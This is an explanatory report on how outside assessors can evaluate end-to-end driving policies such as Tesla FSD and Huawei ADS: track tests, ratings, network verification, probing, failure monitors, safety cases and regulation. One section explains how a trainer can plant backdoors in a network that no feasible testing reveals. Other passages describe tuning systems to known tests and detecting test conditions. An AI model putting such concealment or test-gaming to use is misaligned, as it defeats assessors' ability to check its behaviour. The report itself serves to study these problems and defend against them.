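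Single runs also make it hard to interpret differences between similar cars. Of the two Teslas, only the Model X drove into the roadworks and only the Model 3 hit the boar. The Aito M7 passed the test with the truck at night, but the more expensive M9 failed it. Differences in software or sensors, small changes in the set-up, or chance could each explain these results. At the entrance to the roundabout, the Model 3 first drove into a lane for bicycles and pedestrians, but took the correct lane and gave way when the testers repeated the run.

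Repeating each run ten times would help to separate chance from a lasting difference between cars. The runs also need to vary, because ten passes with the same dummy, light and stretch of road support the 26% limit only for that set-up. A different coat on the dummy or a lower sun might produce a different result.

### Euro NCAP's grades

Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for buyers, grades assisted driving separately from its crash-safety stars. Its *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* (2025) gives grades for nine cars. The Tesla Model S received "Moderate", with 94% for Safety Backup but 30% for Assistance Competence. The test covered the latest version then available of Autopilot, Tesla's more basic system, and did not cover FSD Supervised.

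The Model S got 30% because of weak driver engagement, not poor driving. Under Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026), testers score how well the car assists and how well it keeps the driver engaged, and the lower of the two becomes the Assistance Competence score. Euro NCAP's *Tesla Model S* (2025) says the car excelled in assistance but did not match it with driver engagement. The testers objected to the name Autopilot, to promotional material that suggested full automation and to steering that resisted the driver and then switched off.

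Under the 2026 rules, a name containing a form of "assist" earns ten of the 100 engagement points, while a name that implies automation earns none. FSD Supervised would therefore gain points from its new European name, Tesla Assisted Driving, without any change to the network. The rules also give 25 points for driver monitoring, including whether the car detects phone use, and 25 for how the car responds when the driver steers.

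The assistance score covers speed control, following other vehicles and steering, mostly on motorways and roads between towns. Roundabouts are worth 0.6 of its 100 points. Responding to traffic lights is worth another 0.6, so a policy that regularly ran red lights in a city could lose almost no points.

Safety Backup comes closer to testing how the car handles danger, but its collision tests allow the assistance and emergency systems to work together. If emergency braking stops the car after the driving policy has failed to react, the car gets full marks for avoiding the collision. The score is reasonable for a buyer, who gets both systems, but it doesn't show how well the policy would have performed alone. The two systems can also interact badly. Electrek reports that some cars that had passed Dongchedi's earlier emergency-braking tests did worse with driver assistance switched on.

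Euro NCAP's *Press & media* list from December 2025 to October 2026 contains no headlines announcing new assisted-driving grades. However, the 2026 rules link the grades to the star rating. A car earns driver-monitoring points towards its stars only if it scores at least half the points for both driver monitoring and driving collaboration.

### IIHS and the supervising driver

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, ran a narrower test of the safeguards that keep drivers attentive. Its *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) rates 14 systems. Testers covered the monitoring camera, looked down, took their hands off the wheel and, in hands-free systems, held a foam block the size of a phone. They timed the warnings and recorded whether the car slowed down if the driver still did not respond.

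Of the 14 systems, one was rated "acceptable", two "marginal" and 11 "poor", including both Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Fox Business, *Tesla Autopilot, similar automated driving systems rated 'poor' by safety group*). FSD's attention reminders came close to meeting the requirements, but it changed lanes without driver input, and its lane centering switched off when the driver steered. Euro NCAP made the same criticism of Autopilot's steering 15 months later.

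Both Tesla systems in the IIHS test ran software from before a December 2023 recall, so the ratings are poor evidence about Tesla's current driver monitoring. Neither the ratings nor the Top Safety Pick+ award that the Model Y received in September 2026 is evidence of how well the network drives. IIHS bases the award on crash tests, headlights and crash-prevention systems (*Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards*, 2026).

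### Tests on public roads

China has official testing institutes as well as media tests. The China Automotive Engineering Research Institute tested more than 40 popular models in over 20 traffic situations, such as animals crossing a motorway, and over 30 complex city situations, such as motorcycles cutting in. gmt8press' *62.58%! Domestic intelligent driving has become standard* (2025) reports thousands of tests and the conclusion that Chinese driver assistance had improved significantly overall. That conclusion concerns the whole industry, so it provides little information about Huawei ADS.

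In Southeast Asia, ASEAN NCAP's *IVASA Evaluation Protocol for Intelligent Driving Assistance*, published in August 2026, sets out how to score driver assistance in ordinary traffic. A car earns full marks for a task it completes without asking the driver to take over, and usually 60% if it asks in time. If it meets the same situation several times, the assessors discard the worst 10% of the results and average the rest. They always discard at least one result, so if a car meets a situation only twice, only the better result counts.

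An outlier may be the most important result in a safety test, so discarding outliers makes less sense there than it does when a measuring instrument occasionally misreads. Suppose a car stops at nine red lights and runs the tenth. The failed run scores zero and is excluded from the average as an outlier, so the car keeps all eight points for that situation, loses one penalty point and could still finish with 99 out of 100.

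In 2024, AMCI Testing, an American vehicle-testing firm, drove FSD Supervised for more than 1,000 miles in southern California, using versions 12.5.1 and 12.5.3. Its testers had to intervene more than 75 times, or about once every 13 miles. This tested the driving policy, but the result also depends on how cautious the testers were, and an intervention doesn't mean that a crash would have followed.

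A 1,000-mile test is long enough to measure the rate of interventions this frequent. With 75 interventions, and allowing only for random variation, the true rate is likely between about one per 11 miles and one per 17. A later version averaging one intervention per 130 miles would have only about eight over the same distance, a clear improvement. But 1,000 miles would be too short to distinguish a version averaging one intervention per 10,000 miles from one averaging one per 100,000, since both would usually finish without any.

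### Tuning to known tests

Makers can prepare for Euro NCAP's tests because it publishes the situations, the targets and many of the speeds. In one test, for instance, the tested car travels at 50 km/h and another vehicle cuts in at 10 km/h. The ratings are meant to encourage some preparation, since a maker that improves its braking to earn points may also prevent crashes on the road. The benefit is smaller if the driving policy improves only near the published speeds or learns to recognise the standard dummy.

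Developers can also tune their software to particular routes. Business Insider reported in 2024, citing current and former Tesla workers, that staff who labelled driving video gave extra attention to recordings from Musk's car and from prominent YouTube drivers, and that the software then performed better on those people's usual routes. Tesla may not have intended to mislead anyone, because fixing the faults that important users notice is an obvious way to set priorities. But many people judge FSD by those drivers' videos, and a smooth trip on a route that received extra attention is weak evidence of how the software performs on other roads.

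A tester can check whether a car performs better on well-known routes by also driving it on unannounced routes of similar difficulty. If it needs help every 100 miles on the well-known routes but every 20 miles on the unannounced ones, the results from the well-known routes overstate its general performance.

On a track, the tester can draw speeds, gaps, lighting and pedestrian clothing at random from a stated range. If a car passes at every published setting but fails at a tenth of the settings in between, 29 random settings would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one failure. To keep the comparison fair, the tester can draw the settings once, use them for every car and keep them secret until testing is over.

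Before testing, Euro NCAP asks makers to predict how their cars will perform in every collision situation at every speed, and the laboratory then tests a selection. If a maker submits no predictions, the laboratory runs every test. According to ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026), Euro NCAP will also check the accuracy of cars' speed-limit information on real roads from 2026, not only on a track.

Testers also have to make sure that the car they test is the same as the one customers get. Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025) requires test cars to be randomly selected production cars with the latest software, and Euro NCAP publishes the version number. If inspectors suspect prototype parts, they repeat the test and tighten the selection rules for the maker's next two models. Makers may still pay for tests of their own cars and attend them, but they may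 not alter the set-up.

Buying a car anonymously makes it harder for the maker to supply a specially prepared one. It is less effective against software changes, because the maker can update a connected car after the sale and may be able to tell from its location that it is on a test track. Testers can reduce this risk by blocking updates during the test and comparing the car's software version with that of ordinary owners' cars. After a later update, they can repeat a sample of the runs, including some the car passed, because retraining may have changed its behaviour in those too.

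## Evidence from inside the network

A car may pass tests at many randomly chosen settings and still fail at one in between. An assessor who has the network's weights can calculate a limit on its output that holds for every setting in a range, without test drives. The assessor can also read the values inside the network, or change them and see whether the planned path changes. Having the weights also makes the search for failures faster, because the assessor can calculate which small change to an image would move the output most. In a black-box search, the assessor has to work this out from repeated simulation runs.

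### Calculating the steering for every strength of fog

Bound propagation calculates such limits. Ghalan and colleagues at Western Michigan University applied it to four small networks that steer a simulated Tesla Model 3 in CARLA using one front camera. Two drove on a highway and two on an urban arterial road. On each road, one network had trained only in clear conditions and the other in a mixture of clear conditions, fog, night and low sun.

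The calculation starts with pairs of images. At each of many positions along the road (133 on the arterial), the simulator renders the scene twice from exactly the same spot, for example once in clear air and once in full fog. A dial, s, then blends the two images pixel by pixel:

x(s) = x_clear + s × (x_fog − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1.

The image is clear at s = 0 and shows full fog at s = 1. At s = 0.4, every pixel has moved 40% of the way from its clear value to its full-fog value, so a question about thousands of pixels reduces to a question about the single number s.

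Bound propagation then works through the network layer by layer. Suppose the input to one unit stays between −1 and 3 as s varies. These networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero, so the unit's output must lie between 0 and 3. Repeating this through every layer gives a range that contains every possible steering output, though it may be wider than the true range. To keep the range narrow, Ghalan and colleagues used the CROWN algorithm, which encloses each unit's response between two straight lines. They also cut the dial into 16 short intervals and took the worst result.

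They derived the pass mark from the width of the lane. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, which leaves 0.668 metres on each side of a centred car. If the steering is off by a constant small angle Δδ, the car turns steadily away from its lane, and after T seconds its sideways offset is

y = v²T²Δδ/(2L),

where v is the speed and L the wheelbase. Setting y to 0.668 metres and solving for the angle gives the largest steering error the car can sustain:

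δ_tol = (2 × L × 0.668)/(v² × T² × δ_max) = 0.0120.

Here L is 3.005 metres, v is 8.94 metres per second (20 mph) and T is 1.85 seconds. Dividing by δ_max, the steering limit of 70 degrees (1.22 radians), gives the tolerance as a fraction of full steering. The tolerance is 1.2%, or about 0.84 degrees.

Ghalan and colleagues averaged the steering drift over all positions before comparing it with the tolerance, because a brief error that soon reverses does little harm. A network passes only if the average stays within the tolerance for every combination of strengths, including those that vary from position to position. On the arterial road, trying ten strengths at each position would mean 10¹³³ combinations. The calculation covers all of them in a few minutes on one graphics processor.

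### Results for the four networks

Ghalan and colleagues also drove each network in the simulator at full fog, night and low sun, for three laps each. The table lists the result of the drives first and the result of the calculation second.

| Network | ReLU units | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear training | 5,152 | pass / pass | fail / fail | fail / fail |
| Highway, mixed training | 15,456 | pass / pass | pass / pass | pass / pass |
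| Arterial, clear training | 50,944 | fail / fail | fail / fail | fail / fail |
| Arterial, mixed training | 101,888 | pass / fail | pass / fail | pass / pass |

The calculation agreed with the drives in 10 of the 12 cases. The agreement in all six highway cases is limited evidence, because Ghalan and colleagues used those drives to choose T, and therefore the pass mark. They kept the same value for the arterial road, where four of the six results agreed. In the other two, the car stayed in its lane but the network did not meet the pass mark. The least favourable variation in fog or darkness along the road could push the average drift to about 1.2 times the tolerance, but no drive included such a pattern.

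The arterial network with clear training would have passed a calculation at the end points alone, because its calculated drift was 0.69 times the tolerance in full fog and 0.37 times in full low sun. At intermediate strengths, the drift exceeded the tolerance in both conditions, reaching 1.01 times in fog (at s = 0.41) and 1.87 times in low sun (at s = 0.60). Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failure lay between the test cases.

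This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The excess in fog is so small that setting T to 1.84 seconds instead of 1.85 would remove it. More importantly, this network left its lane on every lap in full fog and full low sun, so an ordinary simulator test would have rejected it. The intermediate strengths can't directly explain those failures, because nobody has yet driven the network at those strengths. The calculation may have missed the cause because it covers images from fixed positions, whereas the camera on a car that begins to drift records the road from new ones.

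The calculation limits only how far the disturbance shifts the steering from what the same network would do in clear conditions, so a network can pass and still drive badly. The arterial network with mixed training passed the calculation for low sun, but in the drives the car used up its entire 0.668-metre margin.

### The distance to a production system

The four networks controlled only the steering, at a constant 20 mph, and a conventional controller took over at the arterial road's two junctions. In the formula, the tolerance is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at 60 mph, with the same T, it would be about 0.09 degrees.

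Each calculation also covers only one kind of disturbance. A half-strength blend of a clear and a foggy image may not look like light fog. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a physical formula for fog, which matched the simulator's images fairly well, but the network reacted far more strongly to it than to the simulator's own fog. They left out rain because CARLA renders it partly at random. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a van would require several parameters, such as the pedestrian's position, timing and clothing. With six parameters, each divided into 16 intervals, the verifier would have nearly 17 million combinations to check at every position.

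The size of production networks is a further obstacle. Tesla and Huawei have not published the sizes of theirs, and Guan and colleagues left proprietary systems out of their survey when there was too little technical detail to compare them. The research model in *World Engine* has 58.3 million weights. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) studied models with roughly 2 to 4 billion weights, which they chose because in-car computers can't run larger ones. The largest verified network has 101,888 units. Units and weights are different measures, so these figures don't give an exact ratio, but the gap is clearly very large.

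The inputs differ as much in size. The highway networks received images of 84 by 28 pixels, or 2,352 pixels, while Elluswamy's illustration of Tesla's system assumed 35 million pixels at each moment. Depth also makes the calculation less precise. When Ghalan and colleagues made a network deeper instead of wider, with the same number of units, the calculated ranges became 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide. If the ranges are too wide, the calculation can't show that a safe network is safe.

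### Reading the internal values

Other methods work on much larger networks but give no guarantee. In probing, researchers train a simple classifier to recognise something, such as a pedestrian, from the network's internal values alone. Theodoridis and colleagues made sets of CARLA images that differed in only one feature, such as whether a pedestrian was present, and probed six models that answer questions about images. Simple probes could easily detect an object's presence from the middle of the vision layers onwards. They often could not detect which way it faced, and all the signals weakened quickly with distance.

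In a perceptual failure, a simple probe can't find the relevant information inside the network, while in a cognitive failure the information is there but the model still answers wrongly. If a car braked late for a pedestrian, this distinction could help an engineer decide whether to repair detection or the processing that follows it. But a successful probe shows only that the information is available, and the driving policy may not use it.

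Attribution traces an output back to the internal values and parts of the image that contributed to it, which helps show what information the network uses. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, applied it to two research planners, GTRS and iPad. They first trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the internal values as features, only some of which are active at a time and which are often easier to interpret than the original values. In GTRS, features that responded to a car ahead also influenced the planner's score for obeying traffic lights. An imitation-trained policy could learn this false cue from recordings of cars queuing at red lights. In iPad, removing the rear camera's image did not change the features.

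Both findings suggest tests that an outsider might not think of, such as a red light with no car in front or a vehicle approaching quickly from behind. The findings don't show how often the planners would fail those tests. Motzkus and Bernhard also warn that heat maps showing which pixels mattered can mislead, for instance when a feature represents lighting or the layout of the whole scene.

### Changing the internal signals

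Researchers have to alter a feature to establish that it affects the driving. Motzkus and Bernhard switched off three features that seemed to harm GTRS. Its score on the second version of NAVSIM rose from 0.496 to 0.593, compared with 0.524 for the original planner without the autoencoder. The planner kept to the road more often and had fewer collisions, but its progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538. Its traffic-light score barely changed, so the experiment did not fix the false cue.

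Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, tested whether features that respond to a hazard also make a planner brake. They edited camera images to turn a green light red or add a stop sign or a pedestrian, and recorded which features changed. In one example, the red light changed the planned path from driving on to stopping. In a separate test, they took scenes in which each feature was already highly active, strengthened the feature directly and ran the planner again. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so one accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the other. An assessor who found a "red light" feature would therefore have little reason to assume that it makes the car stop.

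Simpler quantities may be easier to control. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) identified internal directions in robot models for how fast and which way the robot moves, and these directions affected its choice of action.

### Whether internal signals predict failures

For safety assurance, the most useful internal signal would warn of a failure. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, trained simple probes to predict whether three driving policies would crash, run a red light or stop sign, or leave their route within two seconds. The policies drove in closed loop on Bench2Drive routes that the probes had not trained on. For a policy called DriveTransformer, the probe scored a moment shortly before a failure higher than a safe moment 83% of the time. A monitor that tracked only changes in the car's recent plans and controls did so 72% of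 the time.

The probe performed less well as an alarm. With its threshold set to trigger in at most 5% of safe frames, it detected about half of DriveTransformer's failures and just over 70% of the other two policies' failures. At ten frames a second, a 5% rate means an average of 30 false alarms a minute, though many would come in clusters. Liang and colleagues also used the test results to choose that threshold. With thresholds fixed beforehand, the probe detected 44% of DriveTransformer's failures and the simpler monitor 60%, although the probe still detected more than the monitor on the other two policies.

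In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested whether a monitor needs the internal values. They studied VAD, one of the same three policies, on recorded driving, and counted a failure when its planned path averaged more than two metres from the human driver's. A probe of the internal values scored 87% on the same measure, where 50% is chance. A monitor that received only the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path scored 92%, and adding the internal values did not measurably improve the score.

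This comparison partly favours the planned path, because the path helps define the failure. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated it for plans that touched the edge of the road, which a monitor can't determine from the path alone. The monitor without internal values still did better, at 82% against 78%. They also found that unusual internal values, commonly thought to be a warning sign, did hardly better than chance for image and map features.

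Both studies found that internal signals can predict failures. Liang and colleagues did not test whether those signals add anything to a strong monitor based on the planned path. Advani and colleagues did test this and found that internal signals added nothing, though only in an open-loop test. On this evidence, an assessor who wants early warnings should ask for the planned path before the model's weights.

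### Behaviour that no feasible test can find

There is also a theoretical reason to want more than test results. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that whoever trains a network can hide behaviour in it that no feasible amount of input testing will reveal. Their construction uses digital signatures, which computers use to check that a software update comes from its maker. They add a hidden check to a network that classifies inputs. If fine details of an input form a valid signature, the output changes, and otherwise the network behaves exactly as before. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so under standard cryptographic assumptions, a tester without the key can't feasibly find even one input on which the altered network differs from the original.

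Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for two simple kinds of network, a dishonest trainer can produce a network that no efficient method can distinguish from an honestly trained one, even with access to the weights and the training data. The trainer runs the normal training procedure but tampers with the random numbers that start it.

These proofs concern deliberate sabotage, and the second covers networks far simpler than a driving policy. A trigger aimed at a car would also have to survive camera blur and noise. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest partial remedies, such as verifying the training process, including its random numbers, or adding noise to every input. Adding noise helps only if the defender knows roughly how much the trigger changes the input.

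*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that this kind of hiding is impossible for an attacker who can only change the labels of training examples. The network has to learn the trigger from those labels, so a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the network had can learn it too. A supplier who corrupts the labels on a carmaker's data is therefore less able to hide a trigger than the carmaker is. But the defender must first obtain examples of the trigger, which may be the hardest part.

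### The dispute over access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside assessors of AI systems need more than black-box access. A system has far too many possible inputs for testers to understand it from its outputs, and a developer who knows the tests can change the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Black-box tests also reveal little about why a failure happened, and they don't let an assessor study parts of the system separately. In a car, an outside tester may be unable to tell whether the driving policy or the emergency brake prevented a crash.

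*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box tests as the necessary minimum because they show how the actual system behaves, work for any design, and carry less risk than stronger forms of access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument, since neither proposes replacing testing with inspection.

Makers object mainly that inspection could expose trade secrets, an issue that also arose in the Dutch approval of FSD Supervised. Casper and colleagues reply that assessors can run their analyses on the developer's servers, or work in a secure room on its premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear plants. Contracts and professional rules can bind assessors to secrecy, as they do financial auditors. The technical solution is unfinished, however, because some results an assessor might request could be used to reconstruct the weights.

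A second objection is that the tools are not ready. Casper and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to analyse large networks thoroughly, and the driving experiments support this. The stronger reasons for access today are more practical. Assessors can use the weights to search for failures more efficiently, and they can check the training data for gaps.

Access also need not be all or nothing. Applied to a driving system, the levels that Casper and colleagues distinguish would look roughly like this:

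| Level | What the assessor receives | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The car, or a connection that accepts sensor data and returns driving commands | Track tests, road tests and simulation |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as planned paths, object lists or selected internal values | Failure warnings, and checks of whether the reported objects match the driving |
| De facto white-box | Permission to run any analysis on the maker's servers, without copying the weights | Bound propagation, probing, altered signals and faster failure searches |
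| White-box | The weights themselves | The same analyses without relying on the maker's servers |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the maker's own test results | Tracing faults to the data or to decisions in development |

An assessor can combine outside-the-box access with any of the other types of access. For an end-to-end policy, the assessor could use it, for instance, to count the recordings that show a car stopping at a red light with nobody in front. Anyone who examines the network itself must also confirm that customers' cars run the same version, for example by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights.

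## Safety cases, audits and runtime checks

A safety case combines the evidence about an end-to-end policy from mileage, simulation, track tests and analysis of the network into a single argument. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe its three elements as claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the car stops for stationary vehicles". Evidence, such as a record of track tests, establishes facts. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, for example because the tests were a fair sample of what happens on the road. Putting the argument in writing lets a reviewer challenge it, for example by pointing out that every test used the same dummy in the same light.

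### A small safety case for a motorway system

Suppose a maker wants to sell an end-to-end system that drives on motorways at up to 100 km/h, in dry weather and daylight, without a supervising driver. The top claim might be that version 5 of the software is acceptably safe under these conditions. The maker could support it with six sub-claims (the results here are invented):

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
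|---|---|---|
| The system drives only in its design domain | Tests with rain, dusk and motorway exits | It may not recognise light spray or low sun as a problem |
| The policy is safe in ordinary traffic | 24 million km with supervising drivers and no serious crash | The true rate could be one per 8 million km, and drivers may have prevented crashes |
| The policy handles rare hazards | A simulated search for failures, and 299 clean track runs in each of ten situations | It could still fail in 1% of such encounters, and the list may omit a hazard |
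| A runtime check blocks unsafe plans | Thousands of deliberately unsafe plans, all blocked | The check may share the policy's perception faults |
| The driver takes over in time, or the car stops safely | Trials with volunteers | Owners may be less alert after months of use |
| Customers' cars run the tested version | Matching digital fingerprints of the weights | The next update will need new evidence |

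Small doubts add up when the top claim needs every sub-claim to be true. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of six sub-claims, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 30%. If the doubts are independent, it is about 26%. Extra evidence for a sub-claim can reduce the doubt, but only if its weaknesses differ from those of the existing evidence.

A safety case can also make mileage more useful, because its other parts can justify the starting confidence that conservative Bayesian inference requires.

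The small safety case above leaves out much of a car's life. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) proposes arguments that treat the vehicle as part of a transport service and follow it from development through maintenance to decommissioning. For example, a garage that replaces a windscreen and leaves a camera slightly misaligned could undermine several of the sub-claims even though the software hasn't changed.

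Lee and colleagues point out that safety cases developed in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers design to precise specifications. After validation, the safety case for such a system stays largely stable until the next design change. AI developers discover much of what a system does only after training it. They often argue that the system is no worse than an existing baseline, which may never have had to meet a safety standard itself. Lee and colleagues write mainly about generative AI, but the same applies to a driving policy that its maker compares with human drivers and retrains several times a year.

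### The SimLingo patterns

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a partial safety case for SimLingo, a research vision-language-action (VLA) model that drives from camera images, follows instructions in ordinary language and comments on its own driving. Such instructions create a new kind of hazard, since a passenger could tell the car to reverse while somebody is standing behind it.

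The researchers began with the kind of hazard analysis that ISO 26262 uses. They listed five functions, including processing camera information properly and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine situations, such as overtaking, reversing and waiting at an intersection. They worked out what would happen in each situation if a function failed, and rated the severity, likelihood and controllability of the result. They added "safe events", which describe what should happen when the model follows a harmless instruction, because a car that refused every instruction would never reach its destination.

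They used this analysis to build two reusable argument patterns, one for rejecting dangerous instructions and one for accepting adequate ones. Each pattern divides its claim by driving situation and has blanks that analysts can fill in for other models. The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, but the case limits this to driving in the CARLA simulator, with a camera as the sensor and other road users behaving randomly. Even a complete version of the case would therefore support only a claim about simulated driving.

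Both patterns also depend on perception. "Overtake" is safe on an empty road but dangerous when a truck is approaching, so the model can reject it at the right times only if it detects the truck. Yu and colleagues include proper processing of camera information among their goals, but leave perception inconsistencies, uncertainty and ambiguous or hostile instructions to future work. There is already some evidence that the perception goal is not being met, since SimLingo committed far more stop infractions when Gerstenecker and colleagues partly covered the stop signs in CARLA.

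An analyst could follow the published procedure without finding that result. For each claim at the bottom of the argument, the procedure has the analyst search the system's documents for suitable supporting evidence. Yu and colleagues invite analysts to repair any gaps they notice, but they include no separate step for seeking defeaters, the safety engineering term for evidence against a claim. A reviewer who looks only for supporting evidence will rarely find defeaters.

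### What the standards ask for

UL 4600 requires a safety argument that covers the whole vehicle. It contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and the maker must address each item or explain why it doesn't apply. It also requires an independent assessment and a set of safety performance indicators, measurements tied to particular claims. Suppose a maker claims that its cars almost always keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. If cars on the road follow too closely more often than the maker predicted, the claim is false, even if none of them has crashed.

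The European Commission has tested whether such indicators separate dangerous driving from normal driving. Its October 2026 paper, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, used records of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance ranked a crash as more dangerous than normal driving about 88% of the time, and time to collision about 83%. Both are therefore useful warnings for human drivers, but a learned policy may keep a safe distance and still fail in some other way.

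ISO/PAS 8800 calls for a narrower argument that the AI's remaining errors do not create an unreasonable risk. The developer has to connect the AI's safety requirements to its training data, design, tests and monitoring in use. In an end-to-end system this argument concerns nearly all of the driving, whereas in a modular car it might concern only a pedestrian detector, and other components could compensate for the detector's errors.

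### What an auditor can inspect

A process auditor checks whether a company works as its safety case describes. French proposals published by the research institute IRT SystemX (2020) divide the assessment between audits and tests. The audit would mainly examine the system's functions and design domain, its safety rules, the maker's validation methods and tools, and how the maker collects and manages driving scenarios. Tests on closed sites and public roads would measure how well the car drives in both standard situations and others chosen for the particular system.

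An auditor might choose one hazard, such as a car cutting in on a motorway, and follow it through the company's records to see which tests covered it, how often the policy failed, what the engineers changed and who approved the release. The auditor could also interview the engineers and look for failures that nobody reported to the person who approved the release.

An audit of a company's development process can expose skipped tests or overruled safety staff, but not how the policy behaves in situations nobody has tested. Codevilla and colleagues found that training the same network again on the same data can produce a policy that drives differently, so a company could document its training perfectly and still end up with a dangerous policy.

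The limits of auditing matter for a proposal that the Netherlands presented to a UN working group in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it would require makers to have an AI management system covering data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring. The proposal describes this system as an addition to existing safety management, and as a way to avoid product-specific AI test procedures and re-approving every model update. The management system would give auditors better records to inspect. Avoiding the tests and re-approvals is riskier for end-to-end policies, since in the *ContinualDrive* experiments retraining on one group of scenarios changed results in many others. Good change control makes the maker more likely to notice such changes, but only tests of the new version can show whether they happened.

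### The UN regulation on automated driving

UN Regulation 185 makes a safety case part of vehicle approval, but it is not yet in force. After the vote in June 2026, the United Nations (2026) notified the countries in the 1958 agreement on 30 July. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). It applies only to automated driving (Level 3 and above), so neither FSD Supervised nor the version of Huawei ADS that customers now have needs approval under it.

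The regulation requires a safety case, safety management, monitoring after sale and an evaluation of the maker's test methods, according to the British Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026). The parallel global technical regulation, now number 26, has much the same content. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, says the draft calls for regular internal and external audits and a recorder for safety-related data. Authorities may demand demonstrations or extra tests if the maker's evidence does not convince them. The performance requirements, such as that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", contain no numerical thresholds.

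The system has to be at least as safe overall as a competent and careful human driver. The Department for Transport considers this a higher standard than that of the average driver, since the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. But there is no official crash rate for competent and careful drivers. If it were half the average rate, the distance the system would have to drive without a fatal crash to demonstrate it would double, from about 543 million km to 1.1 billion km in the Dutch example. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises draft guidance under which makers explain how they apply the standard and may combine approaches, none of which is presumed better than another.

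Consumer advocates and carmakers both object to this vagueness. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria. It also warned that under self-certification, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" unless they are independently assessed. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, also asked for clear and objective requirements, but worried about overly prescriptive management rules and the exposure of confidential information. A numerical pass mark would partly address both complaints, but it would also encourage carmakers to aim at whatever it measured. If the mark were based on fatal crashes, no carmaker could produce the evidence needed to meet it before sale.

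The United States cannot easily adopt the global text directly, because federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective. In its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), NHTSA asked for comments on possible conflicts with those standards, and Sidley expects that the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs reports that safety cases are among the proposed topics and that the comment period runs until 31 July 2027.

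Approval authorities have not yet settled how to apply the UN text to end-to-end systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summaries of papers from October 2026, Japan is concerned that these systems offer limited visibility into how they work, that their behaviour is difficult to reproduce, and that root causes are difficult to find after a crash. Japan proposes to identify the issues, discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, and then amend the rules. The United Kingdom found that some of the regulation's requirements have no matching provision for assessing them, so an authority could lack an agreed way to check that a maker meets them.

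Another British paper, written with the country's vehicle approval agency, considers approving an automated driving system separately from the car, as authorities already do with tyres and lights. This could spare a supplier such as Huawei, whose system goes into several makers' cars, from repeating the same audit for each model. But the paper notes that responsibility might become unclear and that a supplier might withhold information from the carmaker. A separate approval would still have to account for differences in brakes, sensors and camera positions, and the paper suggests validating the system in vehicles.

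### How makers release new software

At an investor event in 2019, Tesla described part of its release process, a form of testing it calls shadow mode. New software runs in customers' cars, where it receives the live camera images and makes predictions but does not control the car. Tesla then compares the predictions with what happened. Its example was a network that predicts when another car will cut in, which Tesla improved over several rounds of shadow testing before allowing it to influence the driving.

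A silent trial exposes software to a wide variety of real roads without adding risk. But it is an open-loop test, so it doesn't show how the policy would have dealt with the results of its own actions. It also produces many disagreements with human drivers in which either choice was safe, and a person or program has to sort them.

Tesla then releases new versions in stages, starting with a limited group of cars. If 10,000 cars each drive 40 km a day with a new version, they cover 2.8 million km in a week. A week without a serious crash would rule out serious crash rates above about one per 930,000 km. That is enough to catch common faults before they reach the whole fleet. In October 2021, Tesla quickly withdrew a version of FSD after drivers reported false collision warnings and unnecessary braking, and then recalled nearly 12,000 cars. A staged release limits how many cars have a fault,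 but it leaves customers and nearby drivers to discover it.

Huawei has published more about training and simulation than about the results a new version must achieve before release. Neither Tesla nor Huawei has published a safety case for the system in its customers' cars, so it is unclear what either company would consider a reason to stop a release.

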